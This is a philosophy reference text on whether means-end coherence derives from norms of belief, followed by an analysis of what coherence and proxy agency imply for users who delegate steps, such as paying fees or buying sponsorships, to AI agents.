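The cyclist can also be means-end incoherent. Suppose he believes that he will stop at the bookstore only if he intends to turn left on Bookstore Lane, but doesn't intend to turn there. The cyclist doesn't believe that he will stop, so Setiya can't derive anything from such a belief.

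Harman would say that the cyclist intends only to *try* to stop. The philosopher Richard Holton finds this odd, because nothing is blocking the bookstore and the cyclist doesn't doubt that he can get in. Levy adds that if the cyclist isn't sure he will remember to stop, he can't be sure he will try, so he still lacks the belief that the thesis says he should have. Brunero's objection about the man with the heavy log also applies, because the cyclist can try to stop without intending to turn left.

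David Velleman, another cognitivist, defends the belief thesis by asking what could explain these norms without it. Suppose he intends to fly to Chicago on Tuesday but often forgets to take trips he has planned. If he doesn't believe he will go, why should rationality require him to buy a ticket? Brunero answers that it doesn't, because the norm has wide scope, so Velleman can satisfy it by giving up the trip instead. His forgetfulness may be a good reason to do that, but so may a very high fare, even if he is certain he would go.

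Velleman also asks why people's intentions have to be consistent if people needn't believe that they will carry them out. Brunero replies with the example of Farmer Joe, who grows five kinds of fruit and brings four of them, chosen at random, to the market each day. A shopper who knows this can think, of each kind of fruit, that she is likely to buy it. But she is irrational if she intends to buy all five. So intentions may have to be consistent even if people can intend things that they merely think likely.

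As Lillehammer explains, Setiya later weakened the thesis to say that intending involves at least some confidence of success, or "partial belief". The cyclist meets this condition if he thinks he has a fair chance of stopping. But closure is a rule about full beliefs, so the derivation would need a different rule. A cognitivist could use the rule that if someone is certain that one thing implies another, she should be at least as confident of the second as of the first. If the cyclist is 60 per cent confident that he will stop, and is certain that he will stop only if he now intends to turn left, then he should be at least 60 per cent confident that he intends to turn left. If he knows that he has no such intention, his degrees of confidence are incoherent. This rule helps less when people are unsure whether the means is necessary. Núñez's cyclist, for example, thinks she has a small chance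 of arriving on time without stealing the car.

### Levy on the evidence for the belief thesis

Levy examines the main arguments for the belief thesis and finds none of them compelling. The one Setiya once called the most powerful begins with the fact that people normally express an intention by saying something like "I'm going to walk home", which is also how they express a belief about what they will do. Perhaps this is because anyone who has the intention also has the belief.

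Levy points out that people use such sentences to express other attitudes too. A student who hasn't revised may say "I'm going to pass the exam" to reassure himself, and a five-year-old may announce that she is going to be prime minister. Nobody concludes from this that hoping for something involves believing it will happen. People who say "I'm going to walk home" may also be expressing the intention, much as a groan expresses pain, instead of asserting a fact about the future.

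Even if they are asserting something, the belief may be only what Paul Grice called a conversational implicature, something a speaker suggests that doesn't follow from what she says. Speakers can cancel an implicature. A climber can say that she intends to reach the summit but suspects she won't make it, and her listeners will understand her. But it is absurd to say or think "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining". Levy argues that if intending involved believing, it should be equally absurd to decide to do something without believing that one will do it. The cyclist seems to do this without absurdity, although Levy admits that a cognitivist could describe the case differently.

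Another argument concerns people's knowledge of what they are doing. In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, someone who goes to open a window can say at once what she is doing, without watching her body to work it out. Cognitivists can explain this by saying that her intention already involves a belief, which counts as knowledge when things go well. Velleman thinks the belief is justified as soon as she forms it, because she is aware of it and tends to do what she intends. Setiya thinks it is justified because she knows *how* to open a window. Levy replies that these explanations imply that people have the same special knowledge of what they *will* do, which he finds implausible.

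He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about the belief thesis until somebody finds a better argument for it. He leaves open the possibility that the thesis is supported because it might explain means-end coherence. Cognitivists could therefore still argue for it from Setiya's derivation, if that derivation explains the norm.

### Wallace's weaker thesis

Wallace avoids much of this dispute by assuming less. On his view, intending to do something involves only believing that it is *possible* to do it. Someone may want global warming to stop immediately while believing that this is impossible, but she can't intend to stop it immediately. If the traveller is means-end incoherent and minimally self-aware, she will believe all of the following:

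- it is possible for her to be in Geneva by noon;
- it is possible only if she intends to catch the seven o'clock train; and
- she doesn't intend to catch it.

Wallace argues that these beliefs are inconsistent, so she violates a requirement on belief whether or not she expects to succeed.

Wallace understands "possible" in terms of what people take for granted when they plan. In his example, he has to set out in his car by half past ten to reach campus by eleven. A helicopter could in principle land at ten to eleven and take him to his office, but he has no reason to expect one, so he plans as if it won't come. He also disregards the option of stealing a neighbour's car, because that would be wrong. So he can apply the norm to means that aren't strictly necessary, as long as the person has put the alternatives aside.

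But the word "possible" creates a problem for Wallace's account. Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, imagines someone who intends to pass a test and believes that passing is possible only if he intends to study, but does not intend to study. On that account, he could make his beliefs consistent by deciding that he can't pass. This belief would be rather dishonest, because all he has to do to pass is study.

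Wallace could say that passing is impossible *given what the student currently intends*. But people can intend what they believe to be impossible in that sense. A student does so if she notices that she intends to pass but doesn't intend to study. If Wallace replied that *rational* people don't do this, he would be assuming the norm he set out to explain.

Brunero's later paper, *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, raises a related logical problem. Suppose Hank isn't going to Tennessee. He can't go to Nashville without going to Tennessee, but it doesn't follow that he *can't* go to Nashville, because he could still go to both. Similarly, the traveller may believe that she can't reach Geneva by noon without intending to catch the train. If she doesn't intend to catch it, she should conclude that she won't be there by noon, not that she can't be. Her beliefs would then be consistent,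 although she is means-end incoherent.

Wallace's thesis also explains less than Setiya's. Someone who intends to go to tonight's game and intends not to go is irrational. On the strong thesis, he believes both that he will go and that he won't. On Wallace's, he believes only that he can go and that he can stay at home, and Bratman points out that these beliefs are consistent.

Brunero therefore builds a cognitivist account on an even weaker thesis, that someone who intends an end doesn't believe that she certainly won't achieve it. Suppose the traveller believes that she doesn't intend to catch the train, and that if she doesn't intend to catch it, she certainly won't be in Geneva by noon. Closure requires her to believe that she certainly won't be there, or to give up one of these beliefs. But if she intends to be there, then by this thesis she doesn't believe that she certainly won't be,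 so she violates closure as long as she keeps both.

Some philosophers reject even this thesis. Anscombe describes a man hanging from a ledge who intends to hold on, though he is as certain as he can be that he will fall. Holton accepts that people can have such intentions, even if they are irrational. Brunero thinks the man more plausibly intends to hold on for *as long as he can*, which the man doesn't believe is impossible. Brunero also argues that intentions normally settle what to do and lead people to make further plans. For example, someone certain that she would never write a paper would see no point in going to the library for it.

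Brunero thinks that this is the best account available to cognitivists, but he doesn't accept it himself.

### Mistakes about one's own intentions

On all of these accounts, incoherent people have faulty beliefs only if they know, or ought to know, what they intend. Brunero's 2005 paper describes Alice, who intends to pass a test and knows that she has to study. She doesn't intend to study, but this has slipped her mind, so she has no belief that she lacks the intention. She needn't have the inconsistent beliefs that Wallace's account requires, yet her plans have a gap. Bratman says that failing to notice such a gap isn't enough to make someone coherent.

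Setiya faces a similar problem if Alice wrongly believes that she intends to study. She satisfies his requirement on belief but not his practical one. People can also have intentions without knowing it. In Bratman's example, someone has changed his shopping day from Friday to Thursday but has temporarily forgotten the change. He intends to go on Thursday, though he doesn't believe that he will. Broome suggested limiting the strong belief thesis to people who believe that they have the intention. The thesis would then no longer cover this shopper, but means-end coherence still seems to apply to him.

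Wallace replies that people can ordinarily find out what they intend by reflecting for a moment, so it is irrational for them to be wrong about it. He adds that a sincere and lasting belief that one intends something will begin to shape one's plans as an intention would. If Alice really believed for weeks that she intended to study, she would start keeping her evenings free. Someone might have an unconscious intention, such as to avenge an imagined slight from childhood. Wallace doubts that this person is irrational if he never takes the means to his revenge, because an attitude so cut off from his thinking isn't much like an intention.

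This helps with lasting mistakes but less with brief ones, and a person often needs to intend the means at a particular moment. In a later paper, Brunero is more sympathetic to cognitivists and suggests that they accept that Alice isn't means-end incoherent. People who don't know that a means is necessary are excused, as are people who wrongly trust themselves to form an intention later. Perhaps people who don't know their own present intentions are excused too. But if so, cognitivists have to give up the idea that Alice's plans are irrational as they stand, which made her seem like a counterexample.

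A further worry arises because beliefs are supposed to represent how things are. Brunero argues that Alice should therefore decide to study before she believes that she intends to. If she came to believe this merely to make her beliefs consistent, and then formed the intention to match, her belief wouldn't have been tracking what she intended. So something other than a requirement on belief must explain why she should decide to study.

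### Which way out does the evidence favour?

Even if everyone who is means-end incoherent also has faulty beliefs, the fault in their beliefs may not be what makes them incoherent. Brunero argues that it isn't, because means-end coherence and the requirements on belief favour different ways of resolving the incoherence.

When people notice that their beliefs violate closure, they should look at the evidence. Suppose someone believes that the shop is open, and that if it is open, the lights are on, but doesn't believe the lights are on. If she can see that the windows are dark, she should stop believing the shop is open. If she has just watched a customer walk out with a bag, she should probably conclude that the lights are on.

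Introspection gives the traveller excellent evidence that she doesn't intend to catch the train. She is also sure that she won't be in Geneva by noon unless she intends to catch it. Her evidence therefore supports the conclusion that she won't be there, and believing this would mean giving up her end. So on the cognitivist account, incoherent people should almost always give up their ends. But the traveller could just as rationally decide to catch the train, and she should if the meeting is important.

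*The Explanatory Problem for Cognitivism about Practical Reason* draws the same general distinction. Cognitivists have mostly tried to show that intentions involve beliefs and that incoherent intentions bring irrational beliefs with them. They also have to show that the requirements on belief *explain* the practical requirements, and the chapter argues that such an explanation is implausible.

A cognitivist might reply that the traveller can change her evidence. By introspection she learns only that she hasn't yet decided to catch the train, and she can change that by deciding. This is true, but if she decides to catch the train because the meeting matters, she is responding to a reason for action, not to evidence about herself.

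Other cognitivists deny that the beliefs involved in intentions have to rest on prior evidence. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler hold that an intention is a belief about what one will do, based on practical reasoning. On their view, the traveller can rationally believe that she will catch the train because she has good reason to be in Geneva. This gives her back the option of taking the means. But the importance of a meeting doesn't normally make it rational to believe that one will get there. If it does in this case, then the beliefs involved in intentions are governed partly by practical reasons, and it is harder to argue that means-end coherence derives from the rules for belief in general.

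Brunero also objects that cognitivism covers too little. Rationality seems to forbid believing that one ought to do something without intending to do it, and there may also be rational requirements about means that aren't necessary. He knows of no cognitivist explanation of the first requirement. If another theory could explain both that requirement and means-end coherence, that would be a reason to prefer it.

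### Ratoff's radical cognitivism

Setiya, Wallace and Velleman are moderate cognitivists, who explain only some parts of practical reason in terms of belief. In *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Ratoff (2023) responds to the narrowness of such theories by proposing that all practical reason is a kind of reasoning about what is true. On this view, intentions and even desires are beliefs, and reasons for action are a kind of evidence. He is attracted to the view mainly by its simplicity, since it needs only one kind of attitude and one kind of norm. He assumes that the belief thesis is defensible and doesn't try to answer cases like the cyclist's.

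On Ratoff's view, a person deciding what to do is predicting what she will do. She has evidence from long experience that she acts to bring about certain outcomes, such as her own well-being, for their own sake. She predicts that she will do so again, and this prediction is her intention to achieve the end. She then asks what she is likely to do that would cause this outcome, and her conclusion is her intention to take the means.

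This would close the gap in Setiya's derivation. If the traveller predicts in the right way that she will be in Geneva by noon, and infers that she will catch the seven o'clock train, her belief that she will catch it is already an intention to catch it, so she needs no further step from believing to intending. Ratoff's theory also covers means that aren't necessary, because the likely cause of an outcome needn't be the only possible one.

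However, people predict many of their actions without intending them. Someone may know from experience that he will offend his host at a party, but that knowledge is hardly a reason to do it. Ratoff replies that a prediction counts as an instrumental intention only if one predicts doing something *as a means* to an end, and if the evidence for the prediction leads to the action in the right way. He could say the same about Kamm's doctor, who predicts that she will kill a patient and that this will free a bed, but not that she will kill the patient in order to free it.

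Brunero's argument about evidence is a greater threat to Ratoff than to Marušić and Schwenkler, because Ratoff holds that people form their intentions in light of evidence alone. If the traveller has always been on time for important meetings, her record may support the prediction that she will catch the train, even though she doesn't yet intend to catch it. If she usually sleeps through her alarm, her evidence may instead support the prediction that she will miss the train and the meeting. Most people would advise her to go to bed early and set two alarms, whatever her record. Ratoff might point to evidence that she has broken bad habits before, but someone who has never broken one can still decide to catch the train.

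Ratoff (2024) continues the defence with an account of how weighing reasons for action could be a way of working out what one will do. The theory has to explain how people can decide to act out of character, since they often have good reasons to do what their past behaviour suggests they won't.

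## Must users intend the means their AI agent selects?

Broome, Kolodny and Setiya mostly write about people who take the steps towards their ends themselves, whereas the user of an AI agent leaves many of the steps to the agent. One way to find out what the three philosophers' views imply about this user is to change her beliefs in the Davos case one at a time. The cases below and the verdicts on them are this reference's own analysis, and any of the three might dispute them.

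In every version, a founder asks an AI agent to get her a speaking slot at Davos. She intends to speak there, has no time to arrange it herself, and knows that nobody else will. The agent can use her email account and her company card.

### Three possible routes

The founder thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent will buy a sponsorship that comes with a slot, a 30 per cent chance that it will get her onto a panel as a late replacement, and a 10 per cent chance that it will win her a place through a start-up competition. She expects whichever route it picks to work, and it picks the sponsorship.

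She meets the first condition of Broome's Instrumental Requirement, because she intends to speak at Davos. To meet the second, she would have to believe that she wouldn't speak without the sponsorship. She doesn't believe this, because she thinks the agent would have used another route. So coherence doesn't require her to intend the sponsorship, even though it was the most likely of the three routes.

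A higher figure wouldn't change this. Suppose she has noticed the agent always takes the most expensive option, so she is certain it will buy the sponsorship. She can still think the panel would have done just as well. The second condition concerns what she believes would happen without the sponsorship, not how likely the agent is to buy it.

The figures would matter more if they measured her confidence about which routes are open. Suppose she knows that only one route is open this year and is 60 per cent confident that it is the sponsorship. She is then 60 per cent confident that the sponsorship is necessary, which is too little to count as believing it. At 97 per cent she probably would believe it, although Núñez's cyclist shows that she might still be right not to plan as if it were certain.

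She does believe that the agent has to take at least one of the three routes, which is a necessary means, but she expects it to pick one without her forming any further intention. Bratman's reader still hadn't chosen between the library and the shop at closing time, and had to settle on one because nobody else was going to fetch the book. If a friend had already set out to get it from whichever was less busy, the reader could have left the choice to the friend.

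### A step the agent will take anyway

Now suppose that all three routes require a registration fee of 900 francs. The founder knows this and knows that the agent pays such fees without asking. Broome's second condition now holds, because she believes that she won't speak if nobody pays the fee. The third condition, the "up to you" clause, doesn't hold, because she expects the agent to pay the fee even if she has no intention about it, just as the traveller to Venice expects the donkey to wake her at six. Coherence therefore doesn't require her to intend the payment, though she may intend it anyway, as many users would.

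Coherence may still limit what else the founder can intend. She knows that if she intended to stop the payment, she would block the card and lose her speaking slot. Núñez's norm about incompatible ends therefore forbids her to intend both to speak and to stop the payment, although she can resent the fee or hope the forum waives it. Núñez doesn't argue that the norm is correct, but he knows of no case that counts against it.

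Another difference is that giving up the end doesn't by itself stop the steps when an agent is taking them. A traveller who gives up on Venice doesn't go to the airport. If the founder gives up on Davos at midnight and goes to sleep, her attitudes are coherent, but the agent still pays the fee. If she now intends to keep the 900 francs and believes that she will lose them unless she decides to stop the agent, she has to intend to stop it or change one of those attitudes.

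### An agent that waits for a decision

Suppose instead that the agent won't pay the fee until the founder decides it should, and that it needs her answer tonight. She believes that she won't speak unless the fee is paid, and that it won't be paid unless she intends it to be. All of Broome's conditions now hold. She can be coherent by intending the payment, giving up Davos or revising a belief, for instance after learning that small companies don't have to pay. If the agent didn't need an answer until Friday, she could reasonably wait.

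The agent acts when the founder clicks "approve", whether or not she intends the payment. If she expects to click only if she decides on the payment, the "up to you" clause holds. But suppose she clears her notifications every evening by approving them all, and expects to do so tonight. Then she expects the fee to go through whether or not she intends it, much as Kamm's doctor expects to kill a patient anyway, and it makes little difference that the agent waits for her approval.

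Whether an agent waits depends largely on how its developers designed it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that steps with irreversible effects, such as executing a financial trade or sending an external email, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. It also argues that agents should recognise when a request is ambiguous enough to challenge or to ask a person to verify.

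An agent built this way would probably stop to ask before buying a sponsorship. If the founder believed that the sponsorship was necessary and knew that the agent would stop, coherence would require her to intend the purchase or change another attitude. It wouldn't require this if the agent would buy the sponsorship without asking. Developers can therefore change what coherence requires of users by changing when an agent asks, as long as users know when it will ask.

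### A step the user doesn't know about

Finally, suppose the forum lets people speak only if they give it the rights to recordings of their talks. The founder has never heard of this rule, but her agent finds it and accepts the terms. She doesn't believe speaking depends on giving up the rights, so Broome's second condition isn't met, just as it isn't for the traveller who has never heard that she needs a visa.

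Any evidence she had of the rule matters to whether she is rational overall, but not to whether she is means-end incoherent. If she had skimmed an email that stated the rule, she might be careless, and if she had avoided reading it on purpose, she might be worse than careless, but in both cases her plans would still fit her beliefs.

A message from the agent can change what coherence requires of her without changing her end. If the agent asks her to decide about the rights, she has to either intend to give them up or change another attitude. If the agent only warns her that it is about to accept the terms, she doesn't have to intend anything about the rights. If the agent has already accepted the terms, she has no decision left to make, though she may have many grounds for complaint.

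### What she has to intend in every version

In all four versions, the founder has to intend to start the agent and give it access to her email and card. Before she types her request, she believes that she won't speak at Davos unless the agent runs, and that it won't run unless she decides to start it. Nobody else will connect her accounts. She has to intend these steps even if she knows nothing about what the agent will do with the access. This assumes that she won't arrange a slot herself. If she could just as easily phone the organizers, starting the agent would be only one sufficient means among others.

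She also has to intend to do, when the time comes, what the agent can't do for her, such as travelling to Davos and giving the talk.

Chai and Railton describe people giving an AI system a goal and constraints, and leaving it to find the means. The founder's intention to speak doesn't require her to set a spending limit, but her other ends may. Suppose she also intends to pay her staff this month, and believes that the agent will spend the money unless she decides to set a limit. Then she has to intend to set one, give up paying her staff or revise her belief. So a user can be incoherent in the way she sets up an agent, even if she doesn't have to intend any of the steps it then takes.

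### Where Kolodny and Setiya would differ

Kolodny and Setiya agree with Broome that the founder needn't intend the sponsorship, but they differ on what else she should believe or do.

| Case | Broome | Kolodny | Setiya |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks one of three routes | She needn't intend any of them | She has more reason to prepare for the likelier routes | She must believe that the agent will take one of them, or change another attitude |
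| The agent will pay the fee anyway | She needn't intend the payment | She has no reason to pay the fee herself | She must believe that the fee will go through, or change another attitude |
| The agent waits for her decision | She must intend the payment, give up the end or revise a belief | She ought to do whatever her reasons support | She has the same options, but the fault lies in her beliefs |
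| She doesn't know about the recording rights | She needn't intend to give them up | She may have a reason to give them up | She needn't intend to give them up |

Kolodny ties the reason for taking a step to the chance that it will help. If speaking at Davos is worth the trouble, he would therefore say that, other things being equal, the founder has more reason to set money aside for a sponsorship, which the agent has a 60 per cent chance of choosing, than to practise a pitch for a competition, which it has a 10 per cent chance of choosing. White objects that this kind of reasoning lets people strengthen the case for a bad plan just by settling on it. The objection has less force here because the founder is predicting the agent's choice, not her own.

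The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a laundry example to show how predictions can affect reasons. Someone is less likely to succeed in drying laundry outside if it will rain, if the children will play with the hose, or if she herself will water the garden, so she may have less reason to intend to dry it. All three facts affect her reasons in the same way, although only the last is about her own plans. For Kolodny, then, the boundary between the user's mind and the agent isn't especially important.

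He can also explain why the fee creates a problem in one case but not in the other. If the agent is waiting and the founder doesn't intend the payment, her intention to speak is pointless. If the agent will pay anyway, her intention to speak has a point, and she would not need to make a payment herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who is sure to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would cancel the effect of the first, and then combine with it to form a third drug that relieves the pain. The second drug would help cause the relief, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it.

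When the agent waits, Kolodny would say that the founder ought to intend the payment if the talk is worth it and give up the talk if it isn't. But speaking at Davos is optional for a founder, so her reasons may permit either choice. If so, she would be incoherent even though none of her attitudes was at fault on its own, and Broome's requirement explains this more easily.

In the recording rights case, what Broome's requirement demands depends on the founder's beliefs, but her reasons may depend on something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they might depend on her own evidence, on the evidence of whoever makes or assesses the claim about her reasons, or on all the relevant facts. If all the facts count, she may have had a reason to give up the rights before she heard of the rule, but she had none if only her own evidence counts.

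Neither Kolodny nor Raz has to say that the founder's reasons support everything the agent does in pursuit of her end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Millsap in which Kenny needs a cake and a loaf of bread for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would give him the bread but use up the flour for the cake. An AI agent that works through subgoals can make the same mistake. Agreeing to a sponsorship may please the organizers, which may help to get a slot. But if the user can't pay, the organizers may bar her, as they threatened to do to Heyneman.

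Setiya's requirement, as *Why Cognitivism?* states it, applies only if the founder believes that she won't speak unless *she* does something because she now intends to do it. She has no such belief about a fee that the agent will pay. But the two principles behind the requirement apply more widely. By the strong belief thesis, she believes that she will speak. She also believes that she will speak only if the fee is paid. Closure therefore requires her to believe that it will be paid or to give up one of these beliefs.

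Suppose the user knows about the fee but has never considered whether the agent will pay it. She is coherent by Broome's requirement, because she doesn't believe the payment depends on her intending it. Setiya can say that something is missing, and this seems right, because the user is counting on a payment she doesn't yet expect anyone to make. She could fix this by checking the agent's settings, without intending the payment herself.

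However, this explanation works only for users who believe they will succeed. Suppose the founder now thinks that a sponsorship would get her a slot 50 per cent of the time, the panel route 80 per cent and the competition 20 per cent. Her overall chance of speaking is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.56. If she is only 56 per cent confident of speaking, she doesn't believe that she will speak, so by the strong belief thesis she doesn't intend to. If the agent then waits for her decision about the fee, Setiya can't derive a requirement that she intend to pay it.

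Velleman would say that speaking is one of the founder's goals but not yet part of her plans. Brunero replies that means-end coherence applies to goals as well. This seems right in her case, since she would be incoherent if she kept pursuing a speaking slot without intending to approve the fee.

### Does "whatever it takes" cover the sponsorship?

Even if willing an end includes willing whatever it requires, it doesn't follow that the founder intended the sponsorship. Her end didn't require it, since either of the other routes would have worked. Her end did require the fee, and on the literal reading of Kant she wills the payment once she knows it is necessary. Before she hears about the recording rights, she wills only to do *whatever* is necessary, which she can do without having any attitude towards the rights.

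A driver might tell a garage to do whatever it takes to get her car through inspection. If the mechanic replaces the engine, she can say without contradicting herself that she never intended to buy an engine. She might add that she would have scrapped the car if she had known the price. Her instruction had limits that she hadn't stated and perhaps hadn't thought about.

The tests of intention that Kamm borrows from Bratman support this. While the founder sleeps, the agent looks for a way to close the sponsorship deal and writes again if nobody answers. The founder isn't disposed to do any of this. If the deal fell through and the agent got her onto the panel another way, nothing would have gone wrong with her plans.

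Liao finds some of these tests too strict and could point to the man who passes his allergic enemy the nuts. But that man knows what he is passing and what it will do, whereas the sleeping founder doesn't know there is a deal.

### Does it matter that she could have stopped the agent?

A user who could have stopped the agent has some control over what it does, which may affect whether other people can blame her, but the "up to you" clause isn't about control. The founder expects the agent to pay the fee but has no intention about it. She would stop the agent only if she intended to prevent the payment, which is different from having no intention to pay.

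A stop button can matter more to a vigilant user. Suppose the founder uses hers as an approval button, watching the agent work and stopping any step she hasn't positively decided on. If she knows this about herself, she believes the fee won't go through unless she intends it to, so the "up to you" clause holds.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. More monitoring gives users more chances to intervene. But even with monitoring, a step the agent takes is up to users, in Broome's sense, only if they would stop it had they not decided on it.

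### Could the user and the agent be one planner?

A more ambitious objection is that the user and the agent form one planning system, with the end in one part and the means in the other. Perhaps the two parts have to fit together as one person's attitudes do. Chai and Railton allow that an organized group of agents can itself be capable of agency.

However, philosophers usually take coherence norms to apply within a single mind. Suppose a man intends his family to fly to Venice and knows that only his wife can book the tickets. She doesn't want to go and doesn't intend to book them. The couple have a problem, but neither is necessarily irrational.

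The accounts of coherence suggest several reasons for this. Broome's conditions all concern the attitudes of a single person. Setiya relies on closure, which also applies to one person's beliefs. If one person believes that a shop is open, and another believes that its lights are on whenever it is open, neither has to conclude that the lights are on. In Kolodny's account, an incoherent person feels pressure because she can tell that one of *her* attitudes ought to change. She can also give up her own end by changing her mind, but she can only persuade or order someone else to give up theirs.

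In *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, Roth (2004) argues that intentions can nevertheless pass from one person to another. He rejects what he calls Individualism, the view that a person can act on someone else's intention only by "re-issuing" it, which roughly means deciding the matter again for herself. He compares acting on another person's intention to acting on one's own earlier decision. A woman who decided on Monday to go shopping on Tuesday needn't decide again on Tuesday. Similarly, if her friend Lisa tells her to go to the store, she may simply go, because Lisa has settled the question.

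Roth adds that Lisa must communicate her intention and must have the authority to settle the question, by which he means practical authority, as distinct from moral or political authority. The woman then intends to go to the store herself, in the sense that she is preserving and carrying out Lisa's decision. So even if Roth is right, coherence can remain a norm for one mind. If the woman needs her car keys and doesn't intend to take them, she is incoherent, not the pair of them.

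In Roth's account, the intention passes to the person who acts on it. If AI agents can have intentions, this might explain how the agent takes up the founder's intention to get her a slot. It doesn't explain how the founder could have come to intend the sponsorship overnight. For that, the agent would have had to tell her its choice, and she would have had to take it up.

She might do so in the morning. If the agent tells her to transfer the money by noon and she does it without weighing it up, she still intends the transfer. Roth allows, however, that a crazy intention would make the recipient reconsider, and a bill for 24,000 francs would have that effect on most people. If the agent instead asks her whether to pay, it leaves the question open, and she decides for herself when she says yes.

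Other work on acting together might seem to offer more support for treating the user and the agent as one planner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes the philosopher John Searle's idea of a "we-intention", which distinguishes shared activity from a collection of individual acts. Roth argues that an intention expressed with "we" can commit each participant. In his example, two people intend to go to Las Vegas by car, but only one can drive. If the one who can drive says that they are going by car but insists that she won't drive, she is incoherent. Her driving is the best means they have, though it isn't strictly necessary, since they could invite another driver or she could quickly teach her partner to drive.

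Yao denies that current AI systems share intentions with their users. But the verdicts on the fee would stay the same even if the founder and the agent shared an intention. The woman on the way to Las Vegas has to intend to drive because her partner can't, but she wouldn't have to if he could drive and was already behind the wheel. Similarly, the founder has to intend to approve a fee if the agent is waiting for her to, but not if it will pay anyway.

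The user and the agent might also make up a group with intentions of its own, but people can belong to a group without sharing its intentions. Roth imagines a philosopher who says, without being incoherent, that his department intends to hire someone and that he will do everything in his power to convince the candidate not to come. So even if the founder and her agent, as a group, intended the sponsorship, it wouldn't follow that she did.

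Roth thinks that people who act together owe each other something other than coherence. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast for her to keep up, Sue is in a special position to complain that he has let her down, because he was committed *to her* to keep pace. A founder might have a similar complaint about an agent that overspends, though she might direct it at the company that made the agent. It is harder to believe that she would let the agent down by changing her mind about Davos.

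### Agents that track what the user wants

Some designs would make an AI agent's behaviour depend more closely on the user. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes "symbiotic" agents, which keep track of the user's situation and act under a standing mandate that she can revoke. In one example, an agent notices a critical warning from the user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. It should raise the warning first, wait for a pause to mention the health alert, and summarise the messages later.

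If the founder's agent worked like this, its payment of the fee would depend on her end, but the "up to you" clause requires her to believe that it depends on her intending the payment itself. Someone could argue that the agent's steps are still up to her, since if she stopped wanting to speak at Davos, it might notice and not pay. But while she wants to speak, she expects the agent to pay without her having any intention about the fee, because someone who wants to speak would presumably want it paid.

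An agent could also consider her attitudes towards particular means. If it inferred that she hated sponsorships, it might choose the panel. Its choice would then depend on her preferences, but preferring a means isn't the same as intending it. Ferreira also stresses that such an agent can only estimate the user's condition. If the founder changed her mind without saying so, the estimate might stay the same, and the agent might carry on.

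Suppose an agent took each step only if the user had actually decided on it, and she knew this. Every step she believed necessary would then be up to her, and she would have to intend each one when the time came or change another attitude. She would also lose much of the benefit of having an agent, because it would have to wait for decisions that an agent following her wishes rather than her intentions could spare her.

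The decision could also become circular if the founder left it to an agent that was leaving it to her. Suppose she will intend the sponsorship only if the agent settles on it, and the agent will settle on it only if she intends it. Roth discusses two people who each intend to go for a walk provided that the other does. He argues that neither is committed to walking, because each person's commitment in effect depends on itself, and it would make just as much sense for both to stay at home. The founder and the agent likewise haven't settled on the sponsorship. If she believes she needs it and won't get it unless she decides on it tonight, coherence requires her to decide on it, give up Davos or revise one of those beliefs.

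## Does authorization make the agent's means the user's?

Coherence doesn't require the founder to intend a sponsorship that her AI agent buys while she sleeps. But people often count as doing things they never decided on. If a woman gives her brother power of attorney to sell her flat, and he sells it while she is on a long flight, she has sold her flat, although she doesn't yet know the buyer or the price. She counts as the seller because she authorized him to sell it. Perhaps a user makes an AI agent's means her own in the same way, by authorizing the agent to choose them.

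This would settle whose act the sponsorship was, but not what the user intended or who has to pay. People may have to pay for damage they didn't do themselves, as a dog owner may when her dog chews a neighbour's shoes.

### Ludwig on acting through someone else

Philosophers call this proxy agency. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) says that, under the right conditions, what one person or group does counts as another's having done something. When a company's lawyers file for bankruptcy, the company files for bankruptcy. Some actions can't be done by proxy. Nobody can butter her bread by getting someone else to do it, and citizens don't vote on a bill when their representatives do.

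Ludwig explains the mechanism with the example of a group's spokesperson. The group appoints her and gives her a message, and the audience agrees, at least tacitly, to treat what she says in that role as the group's announcement. When she delivers the message, the group commits itself to its content. Similarly, a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill only because people accept it as one. Ludwig calls a function that depends on such acceptance a status function. A status role, such as spokesperson or judge, is a status function that a person fills by acting intentionally. The spokesperson's words would commit only her if the group hadn't authorized her, and they wouldn't work as an announcement if the audience didn't recognize her role.

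Many proxies make decisions as well as deliver messages. If an investor gives someone power of attorney to invest his money as she thinks best, Ludwig holds that the investor counts as buying the shares she buys. The investor is intentionally handling his investments through her, but he doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares. Similarly, a club that leaves hiring to its president hires whoever the president picks, although the members share no intention to hire those people and may not know that anyone has started work.

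So if an AI agent can be a proxy, the founder might have bought the sponsorship without intending to buy it. This wouldn't show that she ought to have intended it. The investor isn't incoherent for having no intention about shares he has never heard of.

### Garcia-Godinez on authorship

Garcia-Godinez (2026) holds in *Proxy Responsibility* that a proxy action consists of two events, the principal's authorization and the proxy's execution, and that each party performs its part intentionally. When an owner sells her house through an estate agent, she supplies the power to sell and he uses it. She can pass on only a power she has, so she can't authorize him to sell someone else's house. Garcia-Godinez also denies that anyone can authorize a crime, so if someone orders Brian to kill Scott and Brian does it, the person who gave the order hasn't killed Scott by proxy, though he may be guilty of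 something else.

The authorization creates what Garcia-Godinez calls a proxy power, which sets the limits of what the proxy can do in the principal's name. As long as the proxy stays within those limits, the principal is the *author* of the action. Being the author is more than owning the action's consequences, as an employer does when he has to pay for an employee's negligence. The principal and the proxy both intend the authorized action, but the principal needn't intend the way the proxy carries it out.

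It can be hard to separate the authorized action from the way the agent carries it out. In one of Garcia-Godinez's examples, a company authorizes its spokesperson to announce a new policy but doesn't choose her words, and she uses derogatory language. The company has announced a new policy, but it may not be the author of that specific announcement. If it is responsible for her choice of words, that is because it owns the announcement. Ludwig's investor, by contrast, does count as buying the specific shares, probably because the power to invest is largely the power to choose shares, whereas using derogatory language is no part of the power to announce a policy.

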